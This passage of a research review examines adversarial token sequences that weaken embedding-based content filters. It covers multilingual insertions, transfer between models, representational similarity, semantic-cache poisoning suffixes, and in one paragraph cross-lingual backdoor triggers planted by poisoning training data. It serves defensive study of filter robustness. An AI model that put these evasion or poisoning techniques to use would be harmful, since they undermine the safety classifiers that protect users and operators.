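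A classifier trained on several languages may depend less on such offsets. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compares embedding models for a multilingual content filter. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed Malay and Tamil sentences further from their English originals than BGE-M3 did, yet it gave the best results on the multilingual benchmarks. Harmful and harmless Tamil texts can be easy to separate even if both are embedded far from their English equivalents.

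### Foreign tokens in English texts

Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence that tokens from other languages can affect English text. They tested their sticky tokens on English sentence pairs, and many of these tokens come from other languages. On E5-Mistral, the tokens come from seven scripts, and all five printed examples are French or Russian. On SFR-Embedding-Mistral, they describe all 46 sticky tokens as Cyrillic, though one of their examples is German.

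Of the sticky tokens, 22% contain characters beyond the English alphabet, but this is a poor estimate of how many come from other languages. It includes mathematical symbols and leaves out foreign words written in plain Latin letters, such as the Romanian word among T5's sticky tokens.

Liang and colleagues also appended non-English tokens to English requests. A search on SFR-Embedding-Mistral found a Russian word, a Chinese character and an English word, and they used all three on that model and on E5-Mistral. These are the AUCs of the logistic regressions that screen requests.

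| Target model | Nothing added | Russian word | Chinese character | English word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The foreign tokens lowered the AUC by about 0.1, and the English word lowered it by two to three times as much. Even the drop of 0.1 is hard to interpret without control words, because any Russian word might cause a similar drop in classifiers trained on English requests.

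Foreign and English tokens also differ little in their effect on the similarity scores from the searches. On sentence-t5-base, the top-ranked negative word is Romanian, but the English word ranked second is equally strong. On e5-base-v2, a fragment in Arabic script lowers the similarity of paraphrases from 0.95 to 0.84, and an English word lowers it to 0.85.

The exception is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a generative language model whose outputs Liang and colleagues averaged to get embeddings. A Korean fragment lowered the similarity of paraphrases from 0.97 to 0.34, and a Hebrew word lowered it to 0.42. Contrastive training may remove most of this weakness, since none of the four trained embedding models in the same comparison had a comparable drop. But those models also differ from Qwen2.5-0.5B in size, vocabulary and architecture, so testing this explanation would require comparing Qwen2.5-0.5B before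 and after contrastive training.

### Varying the language of the insertion

None of these searches used host texts in another language, so they can't distinguish a token that is harmful everywhere from one that is harmful because it is foreign to the text. An older question-answering experiment did vary the languages of the host text and the inserted text independently. In *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021) inserted a false statement into a passage and asked a multilingual BERT model a question about the passage. The question, passage and statement could each be in a different language, drawn from a set of seven.

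The table gives the average F1 score, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one (100 is perfect). The statement resembled the question but had one changed name and a random wrong answer. One version of the model was trained on English examples only, and the other was also trained on translations of those examples into the six other languages.

| Language of the inserted statement | Trained on English | Trained on translations too |
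|---|---|---|
| No statement | 52.1 | 58.3 |
| Same as the question | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| English | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| German | 33.1 | 39.0 |
| Same as the passage | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Chinese | 37.8 | 20.3 |

The statement did the most harm when it was in the language of the question, even if the passage was in another language. This makes sense for question answering, where the model searches for words that match the question. A classifier has no question to match, so the pattern may not hold for classifiers.

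The Chinese row is more relevant to filters. A Chinese statement did the least harm to the model trained only on English, but nearly the most to the model also trained on translations. The damage from a foreign insertion can therefore depend on the languages in the labelled data, even when the pre-trained model is the same. A classifier trained only on English requests might rank the same foreign tokens quite differently from one trained on five languages.

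The inserted statements were meaningful sentences, which Rosenthal and colleagues translated from English for each condition. A fixed token sequence has to work without translation, which is a harder test.

### Attacks on multilingual classifiers

In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) attacked multilingual DistilBERT sentiment classifiers trained on product reviews in English, German, French and Spanish or on tweets in those languages plus Arabic. They trained a paraphrasing model to rewrite a text until the classifier changed its label. For comparison, they adapted two English attacks that change individual tokens.

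An attack counted as successful only if the new text also passed automatic checks of meaning, fluency and language. Success rates were fairly similar across languages except in Arabic, where all three methods succeeded less often. This doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is more robust in Arabic, because the language models behind the attacks were trained on less Arabic text and may have been worse at generating Arabic that passed the checks.

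Roth and colleagues did not test whether an attack in one language works in another, because they rewrote each text separately and required the result to stay in the original language. Their printed examples suggest that foreign words may affect the classifier. Without that requirement, the paraphrasing model put a Spanish word into a German review and a German word into a French one, and the classifier's label changed both times.

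The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacker who poisons the training data of one or two languages can make a trigger work in languages with clean data. In one experiment, poisoning a single language activated the trigger in GPT-4o across dozens of others. The model learns to respond to these triggers in training, whereas a sequence found by search has to exploit a response that nobody trained into the model.

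### Models for different languages

There appears to be no direct test of whether adversarial token sequences still work on an embedding model for another language. The nearest result concerns machine translation. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that texts altered to mislead an English–French translator were "moderately transferable" to other translators, one of them English–German. The English–German translator also takes English input, so only the output language changed.

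A direct test would use two separately trained embedding models, one trained on English and one on Chinese, and would try each sequence both as the original English string and in Chinese translation. The Chinese model's tokenizer may break the English string into several pieces, and the model may have learned little about what it means. If a word does harm because of its meaning, the translation should therefore do more harm in the Chinese model than the original string. If the harm comes from a quirk of the English model's weights, neither version should do more harm there than control tokens.

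### An experiment on host languages

Testing the new-host-language claim is simpler because the embedding model stays the same. Three models would cover the main differences: BGE-M3, an encoder with a small language offset; multilingual-e5-large, an encoder with a large one; and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which comes from a decoder. The host languages could be English, Danish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Danish is close to English and shares most of its alphabet. For Russian, Chinese and Arabic, Alanova and colleagues have already published baselines without an attack on two of these models.

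The researcher would search for adversarial sequences in each model using only English texts, and choose the 20 strongest before looking at any other language. A separate search in each of the other languages would show how much harm a sequence found in that language can do.

Each language needs the same labelled texts in checked translations, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts for testing and a similar number for training. With a test set that size, an AUC between 0.65 and 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. The dataset should also give a clean AUC of at least 0.8 in every language. JailbreakBench is too small, and Aegis 2.0 may be too difficult.

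Training two logistic regressions per language, one on the English training texts and one on texts in the host language, would separate two possible weaknesses. The English-trained classifier represents a filter that an operator extends to new languages without new data. If a sequence harms only that classifier, the language offset probably contributes to the damage.

Any English word is foreign in a Danish text, so the controls should include words from both languages. The researcher would draw 100 random English words and 100 random words of the host language, matching the sequences in number of tokens, repeats and position. Inserted tokens should also make up the same share of the text in every language, say 20%, because the tokenizer splits some languages into more pieces than others. By chance, a sequence would do more harm than all 100 English controls only about once in 101 cases.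 Each model would have to embed about two million short texts, not counting the searches.

The excess drop is the result to compare across languages. It is the AUC with a typical English control word minus the AUC with the adversarial sequence. The figures below are invented and assume that the tokens are added only to harmful texts.

| Host language and outcome | Nothing added | English control word | Sequence | Excess drop |
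|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Danish, if the effect carries over | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Danish, if it does not | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The difference between two excess drops combines four AUCs, so its margin of error would be about 0.05 if their errors were independent, and probably less because all four come from the same texts. That is small enough to distinguish an excess drop of 0.18 from one of 0.02. With the 200 requests in JailbreakBench, the margin would be about 0.15, nearly as large as the 0.16 difference between those two drops.

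## Similar internal representations as an explanation of transfer

One explanation of transfer is that different models represent text in much the same way, so a sequence that distorts one model's vectors also distorts another's. This explanation fits models that share starting weights. Independently trained embedding models have partly similar representations, but researchers have measured this similarity on ordinary text, not on text with adversarial tokens. Apparently nobody has tested whether the similarity predicts transfer between embedding models.

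### Changing the input or the internal vectors

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change the input, such as a text or an image, from attacks that change the vectors a network computes from the input. They argue that input attacks can transfer between networks, while attacks on internal vectors generally do not unless both networks arrange their vectors in nearly the same way.

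The proof compares two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and gives it the score w·φ(x). The second applies the same rotation to every φ(x) and to the weights w, which leaves every score unchanged.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the classifier has weights (4, −2) and the text is at (0.8, 0.6). If the second network rotates everything by 90 degrees, (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

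| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (4, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Vector of the text | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Vector after adding words to the text | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Score | −2 | −2 |
| Vector after adding (−0.8, 0.4) to it directly | (0, 1) | (−1.4, 1.2) |
| Score | −2 | 2 |

The added words reverse the decision in both networks because each network computes its own vector from the changed text. Shifting the vector directly by (−0.8, 0.4) has the same effect as adding the words in the first network, but it doesn't change the score in the second because the shift is parallel to that network's decision boundary.

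For the most damaging shift of a given length, the share of the harm that carries over is

R = harm in the second network / harm in the first = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two networks' weights. At 60 degrees, half the harm remains. At 180 degrees, the shift makes the text look more harmful. After a random rotation in many dimensions, R is almost always close to zero, with an average size of about √(2/(πH)) for H dimensions. That is 3% in the 768 dimensions of the smallest Sentence-T5 and 1.2% in the 4,096 of E5-Mistral, and the shift is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it.

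The input attack transfers perfectly in this proof only because the two networks give identical scores for every input. Real models don't, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

### When internal attacks transfer

The first experiment used ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights, each about 95% accurate. Adversarial changes to the pixels worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the ones used to find them. Adversarial changes to internal vectors mostly failed on other classifiers, though they occasionally worked at the first layer. Using up to seven classifiers at once to find the changes did not noticeably improve transfer.

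For language models, they optimised soft prompts, each made of 80 vectors that are placed before a request's token vectors and don't correspond to real tokens. A soft prompt fits only models with the same number of dimensions, so they tested eight models in three groups, attacking each model five times. The soft prompts hardly ever worked on another model, but their success varied widely even on the source model, which limits what the failures show.

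The text attacks in the same paper more closely resemble a token search. Gupta and colleagues used gradients to search for suffixes on two vision-language models at a time, then tested them on 14 others. These attacks on the input often failed to transfer. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the target, and tended to be higher when the target had the same underlying language model as the sources.

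Soft prompts transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the original and 12 checkpoints from further training on three datasets. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one used to find them. When two versions processed the same text, their internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Further training had left the internal representations almost unchanged, so the same vector had nearly the same meaning in each version.

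A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less well. CKA compares two models' tables of similarities between the same texts, so rotating either model's embeddings doesn't change the score. The score was above 0.99 for the related versions, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models.

The high values for independent models may come partly from each model's mean similarity, because the CKA formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the centring step. Suppose two models each give pairs of ordinary texts an average similarity of 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their deviations from that average are uncorrelated. The printed formula would still give about 0.71² / (0.71² + 0.05²), or 0.995. Subtracting each model's mean similarity first would prevent this.

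### A text chosen with one model's vectors

A token search falls between the two kinds of attack. It uses the source model's gradient and token vectors to choose each token, but it produces text. The target model converts that text into its own vectors, so the attacker doesn't need to match the two models' coordinates.

A rotation between the models wouldn't affect the search either. In the earlier three-token example, "river" had the vector (−1, 1), the gradient was (−2, 1), and their dot product was 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, −1) and (−1, −2), with the same dot product. If two models differed only by a rotation, a gradient search would pick the same tokens on both. Li and colleagues suspect that differences between token vectors contributed to the failed transfer among their seven search models. If so, the models' token vectors must differ in their positions relative to one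 another, not just in orientation.

To include such differences, let A(x) be the first model's embedding of a text and Q the rotation that best matches it to the second model's embedding, B(x):

B(x) = Q·A(x) + r(x)

The remainder r(x) is whatever the rotation can't account for. If the second classifier uses the rotated weights Qw, adding tokens t changes its score by

w·[A(x + t) − A(x)] + Qw·[r(x + t) − r(x)]

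The first term is the full effect on the source model. The second can strengthen, cancel or reverse that effect. In Gupta and colleagues' proof, r is zero everywhere. In practice, r may be small on ordinary sentences and large on a request followed by 16 copies of one word, an input that neither model is likely to have processed in training.

The search also favours tokens whose effect is peculiar to the source model. Suppose the effects of single tokens on the two models follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The best of 32,000 tokens is about four standard deviations above average on the source model. Its expected effect on the target is only two standard deviations above average, a level that roughly 700 other tokens also reach. Such a token could do real harm on the target without ranking near the top of a search there. This could explain why Liang and colleagues' T5 words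 partially transfer even though their lists of the strongest words do not overlap. For long sequences, the correlation is probably lower.

### Translating embeddings from one model to another

Experiments that translate embeddings between models make it easier to judge the size of the remainder on ordinary text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a common structure, and that this structure is regular enough to learn a translation between two models without embedding the same text with both.

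Their method, vec2vec, uses small neural networks to map each model's vectors into a shared space and then into the other model's space. The networks are trained to make translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones, to return a vector almost unchanged when it is translated there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, one embedded by each model.

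They then tested it on new passages. A match counted as correct if the translated vector was closer to the target model's embedding of the same passage than to its embedding of any other passage in a batch of 8,192 (1,024 for Qwen). GTR is a T5 encoder, GTE, E5 and Stella are built from BERT, and Granite is built from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

| Translation | Cosine before | Cosine after | Correct matches |
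|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 0.56 | 0.89 | 100% |
| E5 to GTE | 0.68 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | −0.03 | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR to GTE | 0.04 | 0.87 | 93% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 84% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.03 | 0.74 | 82% |
| GTE to Qwen | different dimensions | 0.50 | 92% |

The "before" column confirms that output dimensions have no common meaning across different pre-trained networks. For the three models built from BERT, however, vectors for the same passage were similar enough to match at least 99% of passages without translation, presumably because all three models started from the same weights.

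The share of correct matches is much better evidence than the cosines that the translation preserves what distinguishes one text from another. From GTR to E5, a competing method also reached a cosine of 0.83 but matched almost no passages correctly. Its output was probably close to E5's mean direction, and ordinary texts already have an average cosine of about 0.83 with that direction.

These results are also the best of several training runs. In a check with 15 random starts, only three translators between unrelated models reached 80% correct matches in the allotted time, compared with 14 between related ones.

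*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got more consistent results with a much simpler translation. The method subtracts each model's mean, rescales the vectors to length 1 and fits a transformation very close to a rotation. It matched 96% to 100% of passages for all 20 combinations of the five smaller models in the table. This suggests that these models arrange ordinary texts in largely the same way, apart from a rotation and their separate means.

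With the means removed, Dar found an average cosine between the translated vector and the true one of 0.49 to 0.60 for models built from different pre-trained networks, and of 0.61 to 0.71 among the three built from BERT. Squaring these values gives a rough estimate of the share of the true vector's squared length that the rotation accounts for, which is a quarter to a third between different networks and at most half among the BERT models. A translation fitted on paired texts might do better, but the remainder r is apparently large even on ordinary text.

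A rotation can match passages almost perfectly and still leave a large error. In hundreds of dimensions, the vectors of unrelated texts are almost perpendicular once the mean is subtracted, so a cosine of 0.5 is enough to pick the right passage out of thousands. A classifier may depend on the part of the vector that the rotation gets wrong.

### From ordinary text to adversarial text

The translations became less accurate on text unlike the Wikipedia text they were trained on. On medical records, the share of correct matches between models built from different pre-trained networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Part of the drop may be due to the records themselves, since even BERT-based models whose untranslated vectors had matched almost perfectly on Wikipedia text did worse on some combinations. Still, optimised token sequences are far less like ordinary prose than medical records are.

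Results for E5 and GTR suggest that similarity on ordinary text isn't enough for transfer. Dar's translation method matched 96% to 98% of passages between the two models. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested both models, found that transfer was generally limited, and didn't name this pair among the exceptions. This implies that a passage that succeeds on one model mostly fails on the other, although the two experiments may have used slightly different versions of the models.

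A mathematical guarantee of transfer has to exclude this possibility. *SentAttack* (2026), which describes an attack on search engines, does so by assuming that the source and target embeddings of every text are at most δ apart. For vectors of length 1, the similarity between a query and a document can then differ by at most 2δ between the models, because replacing one model's vector with the other's changes the similarity by at most δ, and there are two vectors to replace.

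That assumption is unrealistic for unrelated models. Their untranslated vectors are roughly perpendicular, so δ is at least √2, or 1.41, and the bound allows a difference of 2.83, although two cosine similarities can never differ by more than 2. Even if an ideal rotation brought the cosine between the models' vectors to 0.5, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be 2, which still rules out nothing. The assumption is more plausible if an attacker has trained the source model to imitate the target, but it would have to hold for adversarial texts too.

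Anyone with access to both models could measure the remainder on such texts directly. They would embed a large set of ordinary texts with both models, fit a linear map from one space to the other, and use it to predict the target's embeddings of texts containing the adversarial tokens. If the predictions were about as accurate as for texts with control tokens, the models would represent the adversarial tokens similarly, and transfer would need no further explanation. If the errors were much larger, the models' similarity on ordinary text would explain little about the attack.

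### Similarity as a predictor in language models

Several studies have compared the similarity of models' internal representations with measured transfer, but they studied language models that generate text, not embedding models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 models from three families. They measured similarity by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model, then checking how much these neighbours overlapped between models. They measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

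No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity seemed sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. Angell and colleagues also trained three source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless instructions. This raised both their similarity to the target and the transfer, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation. But imitation may also make two models fail alike in other ways, so similarity may not be the only cause.

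The most relevant result for transfer across architectures is evidence against this explanation. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) calculated rank correlations between CKA and transfer for 13 language models. The correlation was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 across them, so more similar pairs from different families tended to have slightly less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.69 across families. Perhaps some models are easier to attack than others, and this matters more than similarity when the models are unrelated. Similarity was a good predictor only within families, where shared ancestry is already a reason to expect transfer.

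Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at what a suffix does inside a model instead of comparing whole models. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and mainly studied whether a suffix found for one request also worked on others. Their measurements use the refusal direction, which is the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Three properties were associated with success:

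- how strongly the request alone points in the refusal direction, which made success less likely on most of the models
- how far the suffix pushes the vector away from that direction
- how far the suffix moves the vector perpendicular to it, which had a smaller and less consistent effect

The push was the strongest predictor of success on most models. Together, the three properties and their interactions explained between 19% and 69% of the variation in success, while similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5%. Ball and colleagues also examined transfer between two of the models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. A larger push was again associated with more success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to identify any predictor.

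The weight vector w of an embedding-based classifier is a close equivalent of the refusal direction. For a logistic regression, the push is exactly the change in score, w times the shift of the embedding, so a large push on the target model misleads the classifier by definition. This study doesn't show whether the push on the source model predicts the push on the target model for embedding models, which would be more useful to know.

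### No direct test on embedding models

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It studies attacks on semantic caches, which store a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's. The attack adds a suffix to a malicious prompt so that its embedding matches that of a chosen harmless question. A user who then asks that question receives the wrong answer. On four small encoders, suffixes succeeded 92% to 94% of the time when tested on the same model used to find them. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for suffixes found on one model and tested on another.

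| Pair | From first to second | From second to first |
|---|---|---|
| E5 and BGE | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| MiniLM and GTE | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| GTE and E5 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| MiniLM and E5 | 54.2 | 55.9 |
| GTE and BGE | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| MiniLM and BGE | 49.8 | 50.7 |

Transfer is high for the first two pairs and averages 55% for the other four. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* concludes that transfer correlates with model similarity, meaning similar architectures and training objectives. It reports no measurement of how similarly the models represent text, so the two high rates could equally reflect some other shared feature.

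The rates are far above those for passages aimed at many queries. As with the prefixes for single queries, much of the difference may come from the easier goal, and there is no control that just repeats the question's words. In most of the experiments, the attack checks each candidate on the target and tries another if it fails. If the transfer test did the same, its results partly reflect choosing candidates that worked on the target.

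Properly testing whether representational similarity correlates with transfer would take few new experiments. Ben-Tov and Sharif have already tested nine embedding models against one another, so only the similarity of each of the 36 pairs still has to be measured. One could measure the overlap of nearest neighbours on ordinary passages and again on passages with random tokens added, then check which measurement predicts transfer better. Because some models are easier to attack than others, the analysis would have to compare each transfer rate with the usual rates for that source and target model.

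Similarity between two models has the same value in both directions, but transfer often differs by direction, so even a good measure of similarity would leave part of the pattern unexplained. For example, passages from Contriever-ms worked far better on Contriever than passages from Contriever did on Contriever-ms. The analysis should also be repeated without the three related pairs that Ben-Tov and Sharif name. If the correlation disappeared, similarity would explain nothing beyond what is explained by knowing which models share their starting weights.
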